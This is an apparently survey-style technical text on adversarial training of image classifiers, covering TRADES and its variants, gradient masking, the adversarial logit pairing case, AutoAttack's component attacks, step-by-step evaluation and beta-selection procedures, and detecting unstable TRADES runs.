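Other researchers trace the problem to where training places the decision boundary. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022), in *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off*, found that adversarial training pushes the boundary further than necessary along some adversarial directions, which hurts clean accuracy. Their helper-based adversarial training (HAT) adds examples further out in an adversarial direction and deliberately gives them another class's label, which discourages the boundary from moving past them. *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022) also reports excessive margins, but describes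 them as only part of the cause.

Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli claim that HAT notably improves clean accuracy without reducing robustness, but a later comparison shows a small loss. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) list HAT at 59.19% clean and 23.75% AutoAttack accuracy in *Robust Alignment*, while their own TRADES runs reached 55.39% and 24.51%. HAT's clean accuracy is therefore 3.8 points higher and its robust accuracy 0.8 points lower, which is a good trade-off. The HAT figures come from earlier publications, so differences in training may account for some of the gap.

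*Robust Alignment*, from April 2026, starts from an experiment on images close to the decision boundary. Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with PGD adversarial training and picked out the images that it classified correctly but that could be successfully attacked with a budget of 0.8/255, a tenth of the normal one. Reducing or removing the perturbation on these images during training had almost no effect on final robustness, and a suitable reduction improved clean accuracy. Reducing it on the other images badly damaged robustness.

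Their method, RAAT, therefore gives boundary images a smaller, fixed perturbation. It also adds a new consistency term. From two augmentations $x_1$ and $x_2$ of an image, an attack produces $x_1'$ and $x_2'$. The term compares the output on a blend of the attacked copies with the same blend of the clean outputs:

$$f(\lambda x_1' + (1-\lambda)x_2') \quad \text{with} \quad \lambda f(x_1) + (1-\lambda) f(x_2)$$

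where $\lambda$ is now the share of the first copy. Tack and colleagues' term makes two attacked copies agree with each other. This one instead lets the output change gradually between them, as long as the final label stays the same. Like SCORE, it relaxes the demand for constant outputs. A second version, RAAT++, uses a loss based on MART.

These are averages of three runs on WRN-28-10:

| Dataset | Method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
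|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 85.35% | 51.88% |
| CIFAR-10 | RAAT | 87.54% | 51.76% |
| CIFAR-10 | RAAT++ | 82.80% | 52.10% |
| CIFAR-100 | TRADES | 59.51% | 27.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | RAAT | 59.89% | 27.81% |
| CIFAR-100 | RAAT++ | 58.30% | 28.52% |
| Tiny ImageNet | TRADES | 51.14% | 20.02% |
| Tiny ImageNet | RAAT | 49.32% | 21.30% |
| Tiny ImageNet | RAAT++ | 47.96% | 22.12% |

Wang and colleagues claim the best performance on both clean and attacked images, but they count the better of the two versions for each measure. No single model leads on both measures with WRN-28-10. With that network, RAAT improves clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at equal robustness, while on Tiny ImageNet both versions lose clean accuracy and gain robustness, a trade that a higher beta might also have achieved. With the smaller ResNet-18, RAAT leads on both measures on both datasets, but always by less than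 0.3 points over the best baseline.

The baselines raise another doubt. On ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10, RAAT reaches 47.94% under AutoAttack, compared with 47.62% for the paper's TRADES model. The KL-based TRADES models in the SCORE experiments averaged 49.14% on the same architecture, so good training settings improved robustness more than the new method did. Selecting the checkpoint with the highest PGD-10 accuracy may also favour models that do well mainly against PGD.

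Better evidence comes from adding the method to ReBAT, a strong existing training method. On a PreAct-ResNet-18, this raised both CIFAR-10 accuracies in the same model, from 82.09% to 82.76% on clean images and from 50.72% to 51.65% under AutoAttack. The table gives no spread between runs.

*Advancing Example Exploitation Can Alleviate Critical Challenges in Adversarial Training* (Ge, 2023) reported that some training examples contribute mainly to accuracy and others mainly to robustness, three years before the paper presented its finding about boundary images as new. Researchers still disagree about what to do with these images. GAIRAT and MAIL give them more weight, while HAT and MMA reduce their influence or their perturbations. In Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-100 comparison, MMA scores 18.40% under AutoAttack, between GAIRAT's 17.54% and MAIL's 22.44%, so neither approach is reliably better.

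### Choosing beta from a validation sweep

All of these methods still require choosing a weight. The following procedure works for TRADES and any variant with a similar weight.

1. **Decide what robustness is worth before training.** One option is a minimum clean accuracy. Another is an estimate of the share $a$ of inputs that an attacker will perturb, in which case the quantity to maximise is $(1-a)$ times clean accuracy plus $a$ times robust accuracy. In the ResNet-18 sweep, raising beta from 0.1 to 0.2 pays off if $a$ is above 14%, from 1 to 2 if it is above 34%, and from 4 to 5 only if it is above 75%. Yang and colleagues expect attacked inputs to be rare in most applications. But where a single successful attack does great harm, the average is the wrong measure and robust accuracy deserves more weight.

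2. **Fix everything else.** The direction of the KL divergence, the way the code averages it, the weight decay and the learning-rate schedule must be final, because a change in any of them can move the best beta.

3. **Set aside validation images from the training set.** With 1,000 images and a robust accuracy near 50%, the standard error is 1.6 points. With 5,000 it is 0.7. Neither is enough to detect a gain like the 0.39 points between betas of 4 and 5. Using the same images for every model makes the comparison somewhat more precise.

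4. **Train on a coarse grid,** such as 1, 2, 4, 6 and 8. For each run, keep the checkpoint with the best robust accuracy on the validation images. If the best result is at either end of the grid, extend it.

5. **Run AutoAttack on every kept checkpoint.** PGD is cheap enough for choosing checkpoints within a run, but it can rank different runs wrongly. Set aside any run whose accuracy falls unusually far between the two attacks until the cause is clear.

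6. **Discard every beta that another one beats on both measures,** then apply the criterion from the first step to the rest. If two values are equally good within the noise, take the lower one, which usually has the higher clean accuracy.

7. **Repeat the best two or three with new random seeds,** and use the test set once, for the final choice.

In the AutoAttack sweep from the SCORE experiments, the sixth step removes beta values of 5 and 6 because 4 gives better clean and robust accuracy. A beta of 3 is a better choice than 4 because its clean accuracy is 0.71 points higher, which is well above the noise, while the robust difference of 0.22 points is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.27 at a beta of 4. Lowering beta to 2 would gain another 0.68 clean points but lose 0.76 robust points, which is worthwhile only if $a$ is below about 47%.

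## Testing a trained model with strong attacks

The validation sweep uses AutoAttack because a fragile model can score high against PGD. Training with a consistency loss can produce such a model.

### How training can hide adversarial examples

*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) describes gradient masking as the state in which a network's gradients are not useful for finding adversarial examples. The gradients vanish or point in an unhelpful direction, but the decision boundary is still as close to the image as before, whereas in a robust network it lies further away.

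Training can lower the consistency term either by moving the decision boundary away from the image or by changing the loss around the image so that the training attack ends at a harmless point. Both outcomes look the same in the training log, and the training loss does not favour the first.

Flattening the loss can stop a gradient-based attack. Suppose a network multiplies all its logits by 100. Its predictions and decision boundary stay the same, but an image's logits of (1.95, 0.69, 0) become (195, 69, 0), and in 32-bit arithmetic the softmax output is exactly (1, 0, 0). If the first class is correct, the cross-entropy gradient is zero and PGD cannot move. The TRADES attack also fails, because the clean and perturbed outputs are identical near the image. The clean loss and the consistency term are then both zero, even if an adversarial example lies well within the perturbation budget.

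*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* describes an extreme case, a CIFAR-10 model trained with a method called neural level sets, whose gradients vanished in almost every coordinate. The model's accuracy was 79.67% under the paper's version of PGD on cross-entropy and 40.22% under the full AutoAttack. Dividing the logits by a constant before the attack made PGD far more effective.

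Training can also make the loss less smooth. Gomes plotted the loss along the gradient direction for networks trained on single-step attacks and found that it rose sharply near the image and then fell again, so a full-length step lands beyond the peak. One network trained on FGSM images with a budget of 16/255 had 71.0% clean accuracy and 77.0% accuracy under FGSM at 8/255, but 0% under PGD. Gomes repeats a comparison between this unintended effect and reward hacking, in which a learner raises its score without doing the task.

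TRADES benefits from training with a ten-step attack, which is less likely to go wrong than a single-step one. However, this attack always starts almost exactly at the clean image, so a small bump or plateau in the loss there could trap it. A test should therefore also start attacks from random points throughout the perturbation budget.

### The case of adversarial logit pairing

In 2018, researchers at Google Brain claimed a large advance on ImageNet with a consistency loss. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, added a penalty on the distance between the logits $z(x)$ of a clean image and the logits $z(x')$ of its perturbed copy:

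$$J + \frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left\|z(x_i) - z(x_i')\right\|_2^2$$

Here $J$ is the usual adversarial training loss, computed on a mixture of clean and perturbed images, and $m$ is the number of pairs. For the outputs (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.5, 0.1), whose logits are (1.95, 0.69, 0) and (1.39, 1.61, 0), the squared distance between the logits is 1.15. Halving every logit would cut it to 0.29 without changing any prediction, so a lower penalty doesn't necessarily mean the network is more robust. The label loss limits this shrinkage because it falls as correct outputs become more confident.

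Kannan and colleagues' main result was 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet under white-box attacks with a budget of 16/255. The same network design reached 3.9% with adversarial training alone, and the best earlier defence reached 1.5%. They used targeted attacks because they did not consider confusing two similar dog breeds a meaningful failure.

Their attacks took at most ten steps of at most 2/255 each, which can move a pixel by at most 20/255. The permitted range is 32/255 wide, so a pixel that starts near one edge can't reach the other. They did warn that nobody had certified the defence and that later attacks might succeed against it.

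In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) tested the ImageNet model that Kannan and colleagues had released. Raising the number of PGD steps in the released evaluation code from 20 to 100 lowered accuracy significantly. They then wrote their own PGD implementation and ran it for up to 1,000 steps. Under targeted attack, the model classified 0.6% of the images correctly and assigned the attacker's chosen wrong label to 98.6%. Under untargeted attack, accuracy was 0.1%.

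An ordinarily trained network did about as badly at this budget. The ALP network just took more steps to attack, and its loss around test images was sometimes bumpier and lower close to the image. Engstrom and colleagues also point out that resisting targeted attacks is easier than resisting untargeted ones, which succeed with any wrong label.

Before publication, Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the finding but said that their paper's results came from other, unreleased models. The fall from 27.9% to 0.6% is therefore the difference between a figure claimed for unreleased models and a measurement of a released one. Engstrom and colleagues also tested a version trained with labels on clean images only, whereas Kannan and colleagues mainly recommended combining the penalty with adversarial training.

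### What survived more steps and restarts

In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) examined the recommended combination too, on three datasets. They also tested two methods from the ALP paper that need less computation because they don't run an attack during training. Clean logit pairing penalises the distance between the logits of two random clean images, and logit squeezing penalises large logits.

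On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, the default attack took 40 steps of 0.01. The stronger version took 200 steps of about 0.2, first from one random start and then from 10,000. On the other two datasets, with a budget of 16/255, the default attack took 10 steps of 2/255, and the stronger version took 400 steps of 4/255, first from one start and then from 100. An image counted as robust only if the attack failed from every start.

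| Dataset and model | Clean | Default PGD | Stronger PGD, one start | Stronger PGD, many starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: logit squeezing | 98.8% | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| MNIST: ALP, labels on clean images only | 98.5% | 96.0% | 93.8% | 88.9% |
| MNIST: half adversarial training | 99.1% | 95.6% | 93.1% | 88.2% |
| MNIST: half adversarial training with ALP | 98.3% | 97.2% | 95.3% | 89.9% |
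| CIFAR-10: logit squeezing | 81.7% | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% |
| CIFAR-10: ALP, labels on clean images only | 71.5% | 23.6% | 11.7% | 10.7% |
| CIFAR-10: half adversarial training | 73.8% | 18.6% | 8.0% | 7.3% |
| CIFAR-10: half adversarial training with ALP | 70.4% | 21.8% | 11.5% | 10.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet: logit squeezing | 49.4% | 12.8% | 1.3% | 0.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet: ALP, labels on clean images only | 53.5% | 17.2% | 2.0% | 0.8% |
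| Tiny ImageNet: released ALP model | 72.0% | 31.8% | 10.0% | 3.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet: half adversarial training | 46.3% | 25.1% | 13.5% | 9.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet: half adversarial training with ALP | 45.2% | 26.3% | 18.7% | 13.5% |

"Half" means that half of the labelled images in each batch were adversarial. The Tiny ImageNet attacks were targeted.

The robustness of logit squeezing and clean logit pairing collapses on all three datasets, with clean logit pairing falling from 62.4% to 4.1% on MNIST. Kannan and colleagues were surprised that pairing random images, usually of different classes, gave high robustness. Such a penalty contains no information about perturbations, so the high robustness was a reason to doubt the attack used to measure it.

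With labels on clean images only, ALP collapses on Tiny ImageNet but is as robust as half adversarial training on MNIST and more robust on CIFAR-10. Adding ALP to half adversarial training raises accuracy under the strongest attack by 1.7 points on MNIST, 3.2 on CIFAR-10 and 4.1 on Tiny ImageNet. Each figure comes from 1,000 test images, with a standard error of about one point, so the MNIST gain could be chance. When every labelled image is adversarial, adding ALP changes accuracy by −2.3, −0.3 and +0.2 points respectively. ALP seems to help most when adversarial training is incomplete.

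Mosbach and colleagues were unsure whether the gains reflect real robustness or a distorted loss surface that even their strongest attack could not fully search. The shape of the loss surface isn't enough to tell which. On MNIST, the ALP model trained with clean labels had a local maximum of the loss right at the input, as a model with masked gradients might, but it withstood an attack with 10,000 restarts.

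### Whether TRADES is different enough

Like TRADES, the ALP version that Engstrom and colleagues tested combines a label loss on the clean image with a penalty on the distance between two outputs. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless call the differences between the two methods fundamental. The ALP attack raises cross-entropy, while the TRADES attack raises the same divergence that training then lowers. ALP penalises the distance between logits, while TRADES uses a classification-calibrated loss that follows from Zhang and colleagues' theorems.

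The choice of training attack can't be the whole explanation. MART trains on a cross-entropy attack and keeps much of its robustness under AutoAttack. ALP on ImageNet trained on targeted attacks, which do seem to produce weaker models. On Tiny ImageNet, half adversarial training reached 17.9% accuracy against Mosbach and colleagues' strongest attack when its training attacks were untargeted, compared with 9.4% when they were targeted. But ALP with clean labels still fell to 1.4% even when trained on untargeted attacks.

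The evidence on the choice of distance is also mixed. Squared distance on logits is sensitive to changes that don't affect the output. Adding 1 to every perturbed logit in the earlier example raises the squared distance from 1.15 to 4.87, while the KL divergence stays at 0.21. Kannan and colleagues thought this sensitivity might be an advantage. They compared ALP with virtual adversarial training on MNIST, using the KL divergence in both directions, and found ALP consistently better. But their evaluation used a 40-step attack like the default one in the table, which is too weak to establish which distance is better. Models trained with the improved KL loss, which contains a squared error on logit gaps, do well under AutoAttack, so using a squared logit distance doesn't rule out robustness.

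The theorem for binary classification doesn't extend to the KL loss used for ten classes. It also concerns the true worst-case perturbation within the budget, and masking arises when the training attack fails to find that perturbation. No theorem about the loss can therefore guarantee that a trained TRADES model is free of masking.

None of these papers varies one factor at a time on the same dataset. ALP failed on ImageNet at 16/255, whereas the TRADES results come from CIFAR-10 at half that budget, so the comparison doesn't show that TRADES would have succeeded where ALP failed. It therefore makes sense to test each trained model. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) gives another reason to do so, since it examines TRADES runs whose robustness was overestimated.

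### The four attacks in AutoAttack

AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as robust only if all four fail. Croce and Hein tested 49 deterministic models with it. For each attack, the last column gives the largest gap on any one model between accuracy under that attack and accuracy under the strongest of the four.

| Attack | What it looks for | Effort per image | Worst shortfall |
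|---|---|---|---|
| APGD on cross-entropy | the highest cross-entropy | 100 steps | 89 points |
| Targeted APGD on DLR | a chosen wrong class | 100 steps for each of 9 classes | under 12 points |
| Targeted FAB | the smallest change that alters the label | 100 steps for each of 9 classes | 59 points |
| Square Attack | a lower margin, by random search | 5,000 queries | 70 points |

Auto-PGD (APGD) avoids relying on a badly chosen step size by adjusting the step size as it runs. It starts with a step of $2\epsilon$, which can take a pixel from one edge of the budget to the other. It checks its progress at set points during the run (steps 22, 41, 57 and so on, for a run of 100). If fewer than 75% of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving at the current step size, it halves the step size and returns to the best point found so far. The early steps therefore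 explore the whole budget, and the later ones refine the best point. Each step also carries over part of the previous movement (momentum).

Cross-entropy can still flatten out, so another attack in the ensemble uses the difference of logits ratio (DLR). Its untargeted form is

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

where $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. For the logits (1.95, 0.69, 0) with the first class correct, the ratio is −0.65. It is still −0.65 if the network multiplies its logits by 100, so inflated confidence no longer hides the direction to the boundary. For the perturbed logits (1.39, 1.61, 0) it is 0.14, and a positive value always means a wrong prediction. AutoAttack uses a targeted form that aims at the nine highest-scoring wrong classes in turn. That form also needs the fourth-largest logit, so it does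 not work for a classifier with only two or three classes.

FAB approximates the boundary between the correct class and a target class as a flat surface and looks for the nearest point on it. It uses gradients of the logits rather than of a loss, and can work on models where PGD fails because of misleading loss gradients. It can also fail completely, as on one CIFAR-10 model where it left accuracy at its clean value of 79.28%, while Square Attack reduced it to 20.44%.

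Square Attack uses random search and the model's output scores, so masked gradients don't affect it. It was the strongest of the four attacks on every MNIST model but usually the weakest on sound CIFAR-10 models, where useful gradients make the other attacks more efficient. On the model where FAB failed, the full ensemble reduced accuracy to 18.50%, lower than any single attack did, because different attacks succeeded on different images.

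AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the published figure for 48 of the 49 models. The difference was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for 8. For the remaining model, AutoAttack's result was within 0.03 points of the result from an attack with 180 restarts, which needs far more computation.

### The original TRADES model under attack

Several groups have attacked the WRN-34-10 that Zhang and colleagues trained with a beta of 6 and a budget of 0.031. The results, from the weakest attack to the strongest, are:

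| Attack on the CIFAR-10 model | Who ran it | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Zhang and colleagues | 84.92% |
| Carlini–Wagner | Zhang and colleagues | 81.24% |
| DeepFool | Zhang and colleagues | 61.38% |
| Square Attack | Croce and Hein | 59.43% |
| PGD-20 | Zhang and colleagues | 56.61% |
| PGD-1000 | Zhang and colleagues | 56.43% |
| APGD on cross-entropy | Croce and Hein | 55.28% |
| Targeted FAB | Croce and Hein | 53.45% |
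| Targeted APGD on DLR | Croce and Hein | 53.10% |
| AutoAttack | Croce and Hein | 53.08% |

Increasing PGD from 20 to 1,000 steps broke 18 more of the 10,000 test images for the TRADES model. A different loss and a better choice of step size broke more than 300 others. Robust accuracy fell by 3.53 points in total from PGD-20 to AutoAttack, which leaves 94% of the reported figure, so the model was somewhat overrated but most of its robustness was real. For ALP, Engstrom and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 0.6%, about 2% of the claimed figure.

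Running many weak attacks does not replace running a strong one. DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner add nothing to the evidence from PGD-20, and the Carlini–Wagner run ranks the models wrongly. In that run, the TRADES model with a beta of 1 has an accuracy of 84.03%, higher than that of the more robust model, because accuracy under such a weak attack mostly reflects clean accuracy.

Transferred attacks gave an early sign that the model's gradients were informative. The model with a beta of 1 scored 87.60% on adversarial examples made using an ordinary network and 70.14% on those made using an adversarially trained one, but only 49.14% when PGD-20 used the model's own gradients. Misleading gradients would have made the PGD-20 attack less effective.

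On MNIST, the TRADES model's accuracy fell from 95.60% under PGD-1000 to about 92.8% under AutoAttack. Square Attack was stronger than any gradient-based attack, so the gradients were slightly less reliable, but accuracy again did not collapse.

Yu, Gao and Xu's *LAFEAT* lowered the CIFAR-10 figure a little further by using the network's intermediate layers. It freezes the model and trains a small classifier on the features from one of these layers. The attack then follows the gradient of a weighted mixture of that classifier's logits and the model's own, trying several weights and target classes. An example counts as a success only if it fools the original model.

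LAFEAT lowered the TRADES model's accuracy to 52.98% with at most 6,000 forward passes per image, compared with 8,300 for AutoAttack. With 100,000 passes it lowered accuracy to 52.94%, which is 14 fewer correctly classified images than under AutoAttack. Its advantage over AutoAttack is greater on some other models. Feature scattering, whose training attack also pushes the network's response to a perturbed image away from its response to the clean one, had a reported accuracy of 60.6%. AutoAttack lowered this to 36.64% and LAFEAT to 35.94%. Yu and colleagues thus improved on AutoAttack more where PGD had overestimated robustness, and very little on TRADES.

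In their 2026 experiments, Teymourian et al. and Wang et al. still use AutoAttack as the main measure. A newer attack may lower the TRADES figure of 52.94%.

### A test procedure

The following order puts the tests that need little compute first. They find most mistakes in the attack code and most models with severe gradient masking before the compute-heavy run.

1. **Check the set-up.** Put the model in evaluation mode, confirm that its clean accuracy matches the value from training, and verify that every attacked image stays within the budget and the valid range of brightness. Any preprocessing the deployed system uses belongs inside the attacked model.

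2. **Vary the step size of PGD.** On about 1,000 images, try steps of $\epsilon/10$, $\epsilon/4$ and $2\epsilon$, with random starts. Croce and Hein found that PGD with momentum and a step of $\epsilon/4$ was most often the best of their fixed settings. For logit squeezing on MNIST, the effective step was about two thirds of the budget.

3. **Add steps and restarts until accuracy levels off.** Compare 20, 100 and 1,000 steps, then 1, 10 and 100 starts, and count an image as robust only if it survives all of them. On some images in Mosbach and colleagues' tests, only a few of 10,000 starts raised the loss enough to guarantee a wrong answer.

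4. **Change the loss.** Run the same attack on the DLR loss or the margin between logits. A much lower accuracy than under cross-entropy suggests that the outputs have saturated. Dividing the logits by 10, 100 and 1,000 before computing cross-entropy is a quick check, since this cannot change any prediction.

5. **Raise the budget** in stages, from zero to the full range of brightness. Accuracy should fall steadily and reach zero. Once the budget is half the range, the attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, and no classifier can then tell the classes apart.

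6. **Run an attack that does not use the model's gradients,** such as Square Attack or SPSA, and transfer examples from an independently trained robust network.

7. **Run AutoAttack on the whole test set** and keep the results of the four attacks separately. The combined figure measures robustness, while the gaps between the attacks help to explain a fall.

8. **Design an attack for this model if anything looks wrong.** Possible changes are to maximise the training loss itself, to start from examples that fooled another model, or to use intermediate features as LAFEAT does.

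These are the main warning signs, with cases from the tests of Mosbach and colleagues and of Gomes:

| Warning sign | Example | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| A black-box attack beats a white-box one | Logit squeezing on MNIST: 54.1% under SPSA, 70.6% under default PGD | The white-box attack is too weak, because it had more information |
| More steps or restarts keep lowering accuracy | The same model: 70.6%, 39.0%, 5.0% | Accuracy has not levelled off, so no figure so far is reliable |
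| Doubling the budget changes little | Adversarial interpolation, a published defence: 73.5% at 8/255 and 70.0% at 16/255 under PGD | A model trained with PGD fell from 29.5% to 8.0% |
| An unlimited budget leaves accuracy above zero | The same defence: 4.0% | The attack failed, since a successful example must exist |
| A single step does far worse than many | An FGSM-trained model: 77.0% under FGSM, 0% under PGD | The gradient at the image points the wrong way over longer distances |

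A warning sign is a reason to try a better attack, but it does not by itself prove that the model lacks robustness. SPSA also lowered accuracy more than default PGD did on Mosbach and colleagues' fully adversarially trained MNIST network (to 92.9%, against 95.2%), because the default PGD settings were poor. That network still had 88.0% accuracy after 10,000 restarts.

Passing a test for masking does not rule masking out, either. In Gomes's results, feature scattering's accuracy fell to 0% under an unlimited budget, as it should, yet it also fell from 67.5% under PGD to 39.0% under AutoAttack. SPSA lowered logit squeezing's accuracy only to 54.1%, while PGD with restarts lowered it to 5.0%. MART also passed the checks for masking in its own paper, but later lost its lead under AutoAttack.

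The report should give the norm, the budget, the number of test images, the version of AutoAttack and the accuracy under each component. With 10,000 images and an accuracy near 53%, the standard error from sampling alone is about half a percentage point. A table of PGD results with different numbers of steps and restarts also helps readers see whether the attack had levelled off.

### What AutoAttack cannot certify

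AutoAttack, like any attack, gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. A lower bound requires a certification method, which proves that no permitted perturbation can change certain predictions. For one MNIST model trained with such a method, Croce and Hein report a certified lower bound of 93.32% and an AutoAttack accuracy of 93.96%, so the true robust accuracy at that perturbation budget lies between these figures. The original TRADES model has an upper bound from AutoAttack but no comparable lower bound, and the certification methods available when Croce and Hein wrote guaranteed much less robustness on CIFAR-10 than adversarial training appeared to achieve.

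Croce and Hein describe AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and do not claim that it is the strongest possible attack. Its settings are public and never adapt to the model, so a defence can be tuned, deliberately or by repeated selection, until its four attacks do poorly. LAFEAT, which has access to other parts of the model, can find adversarial examples that AutoAttack misses. For a defence based on manifold regularisation with a reported accuracy of 77.68%, accuracy was 1.35% under AutoAttack and 0.22% under LAFEAT.

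Models that give random outputs need a different procedure. Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at each APGD step and repeated the evaluation five times. They left out FAB because its examples lie right at the decision boundary, where a random change in the model easily undoes them. Under this procedure, one defence's accuracy fell from a reported 52.8% to 26.3%. Results from the standard version would be hard to interpret for a model with active dropout or random preprocessing.

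The result also applies only to the norm and budget used in the test. An accuracy of 53.08% at a budget of 0.031 in the maximum norm does not guarantee robustness at 0.062, or against rotations, coloured patches or changes in lighting.

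## Detecting and correcting instability during training

The TRADES model that Zhang and colleagues released kept 94% of its PGD-20 accuracy under AutoAttack, but a new run of the same method may do far worse. For *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks with TRADES from many random seeds. Some runs ended with masked gradients while others with identical settings did not. These are results on CIFAR-100:

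| Run | PGD-10 | AutoAttack | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 24.4% | 20.3% | 83% |
| Unstable, same settings | 28.7% | 10.4% | 36% |
| Beta of 1 and a decaying learning rate, mean of three runs | 28.8% | 4.8% | 17% |

The unstable run has the higher PGD-10 accuracy, so someone who trains several seeds and keeps the one with the best PGD accuracy would keep the wrong model. The mean in the third row is 4.8%, so no single run can have exceeded 14.4%, and one bad run cannot explain the low average.

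### Which settings make it more likely

Li and colleagues count a run as unstable if its accuracy is at least 8 points higher under PGD-10 than under Square Attack, the gradient-free attack in AutoAttack. Square Attack is normally weaker than PGD-10 on a sound CIFAR-10 model, such as the released TRADES model, so a gap this large is strong evidence of gradient masking. However, the criterion misses milder cases of masking.

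They varied four settings and compared how often runs became unstable:

| Setting | Unstable runs are more frequent with | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Beta | a lower value | the clean loss has more influence on each update |
| Batch size | smaller batches | there are more updates per epoch, with noisier gradients |
| Learning rate | a higher rate | each update moves the weights further |
| Dataset | CIFAR-100 rather than CIFAR-10 | there are ten times as many classes and a tenth as many images of each |

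The eight-point threshold biases the results against the finding in the last row. Eight points is a third of a typical PGD-10 accuracy on CIFAR-100 but only about a sixth on CIFAR-10, so a CIFAR-100 run must lose a larger share of its accuracy to be counted.

A low beta is attractive because it preserves clean accuracy, and people still use it. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) fixes beta at 1 for its whole benchmark so that TRADES has no extra parameter to tune. That benchmark uses larger images, and there is no evidence that its models are unstable. But the CIFAR-100 runs did worst at a beta of 1, so results at that setting need to be checked with a strong attack.

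Few researchers train with enough seeds to notice the problem. If one run in ten ends up masked, none of three runs will be masked 73% of the time. It takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one masked run.

### Measuring whether the training attack still works

Four measurements can reveal gradient masking before anyone runs AutoAttack. Each tests whether the training attack still finds adversarial examples.

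**First-order stationary condition (FOSC).** Let $g$ be the gradient of the attack's loss at the perturbed image $x'$, and let $\delta = x' - x$. Then

$$c(x') = \max_{\|u-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \langle u - x', g\rangle = \epsilon\|g\|_1 - \langle \delta, g\rangle$$

This is the amount by which the attack could still raise its loss if the loss were linear. For example, suppose an image has three pixels, the budget is 8, the perturbation is (8, −8, 8) and the gradient is (0.5, −0.2, −0.1). The first term, the budget times the sum of the absolute gradients, is 8 × 0.8 = 6.4. The second, the inner product of the perturbation and the gradient, is 4 + 1.6 − 0.8 = 4.8, so the value is 1.6. All of it comes from the third pixel, because moving that pixel's perturbation from 8 to −8 would raise the linear loss by 16 × 0.1 = 1.6. When every pixel is at the edge of the budget its gradient points to,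 the value is zero and the attack has converged.

A high FOSC means that the attack ran out of steps or that the gradient kept changing direction. A low value is less informative, because if the outputs have saturated, $g$ and the FOSC are both zero even though the attack has done nothing. The FOSC therefore detects a jagged loss surface but not a flat one. It also grows with the scale of the loss, so a threshold from one set-up will not suit another. Dividing it by $\epsilon\|g\|_1$ gives a number between 0 and 2 that is easier to compare between runs.

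**Gradient cosine similarity.** With $g^s$ and $g^t$ for the gradients at two attack steps,

$$\cos(g^s, g^t) = \frac{\langle g^s, g^t\rangle}{\|g^s\|_2\,\|g^t\|_2}$$

Values near 1 mean that the attack keeps climbing in one direction, while values near 0 mean that the previous step is little guide to the next, as on a jagged surface.

Cosine similarity is poor evidence of a model's robustness. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded complete PGD paths for small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing, using 3,000 correctly classified images per model. Adversarially trained models with very different robust accuracies had similar cosine and loss curves. The number of steps before the prediction changed distinguished the models better. These results come from one small architecture on an easy dataset, so they aren't conclusive, but they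 suggest using cosine similarity only to spot a sudden change within a run.

**The gap between clean and adversarial training accuracy.** While the training attack works, the model classifies fewer perturbed training images correctly than clean ones. This gap closes if the attack stops working, but it also closes when a network memorises its training set. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, trained a TRADES model without augmentation or weight decay that reached 99.73% clean and 99.65% robust accuracy on its training images, but only 37.47% robust accuracy on test images. If the gap closes gradually late in training, the cause is probably memorisation, but if it closes within an epoch or two, the attack may have stopped working.

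**The gradient of the consistency term.** This is the size of the update that the KL divergence asks for,

$$G_{KL} = \left\|\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(p(x)\,\|\,p(x'))\right\|_2$$

measured separately from the gradient of the clean loss. In Dong and colleagues' experiments with random labels, the KL gradient started much smaller than the clean gradient and overtook it as training went on, so a slow rise can be part of normal training. Li and colleagues associate instability with sudden spikes. Measuring the two gradients separately takes an extra backward pass, which is affordable on a few batches per epoch.

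### Self-healing and the noise remedy

Some unstable runs recover without help, which Li and colleagues call self-healing. The overestimation disappears, and PGD and AutoAttack agree again about as well as in a regular run. One plausible explanation is that an update happens to move the weights out of the masked region, the attack then finds large divergences, and the resulting spike in the KL gradient pushes the weights further away. The spikes are consistent with this explanation, but they are also consistent with a large update causing the masking.

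Checkpoint selection is riskier when a training run recovers from gradient masking on its own. Masking inflates PGD accuracy, so a script that saves the epoch with the highest PGD-10 accuracy will tend to save a masked epoch instead of one from after the recovery.

The remedy is meant to make recovery happen sooner. When the FOSC exceeds a threshold, training adds Gaussian noise to the inputs for ten batches and then continues as before. With the usual batch size of 128, ten batches are about 2.6% of a CIFAR epoch, so this takes almost no extra compute. The noise can train the network at points around each image that the attack was no longer reaching, although noise alone does not make a network robust.

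The paper gives no numerical threshold for the FOSC, so a user has to derive one from a run that AutoAttack has confirmed as sound. Besides noise, Li and colleagues recommend safer settings, or retraining when overestimation appears. Retraining with a new seed is the easiest of these options to trust because it leaves TRADES unchanged.

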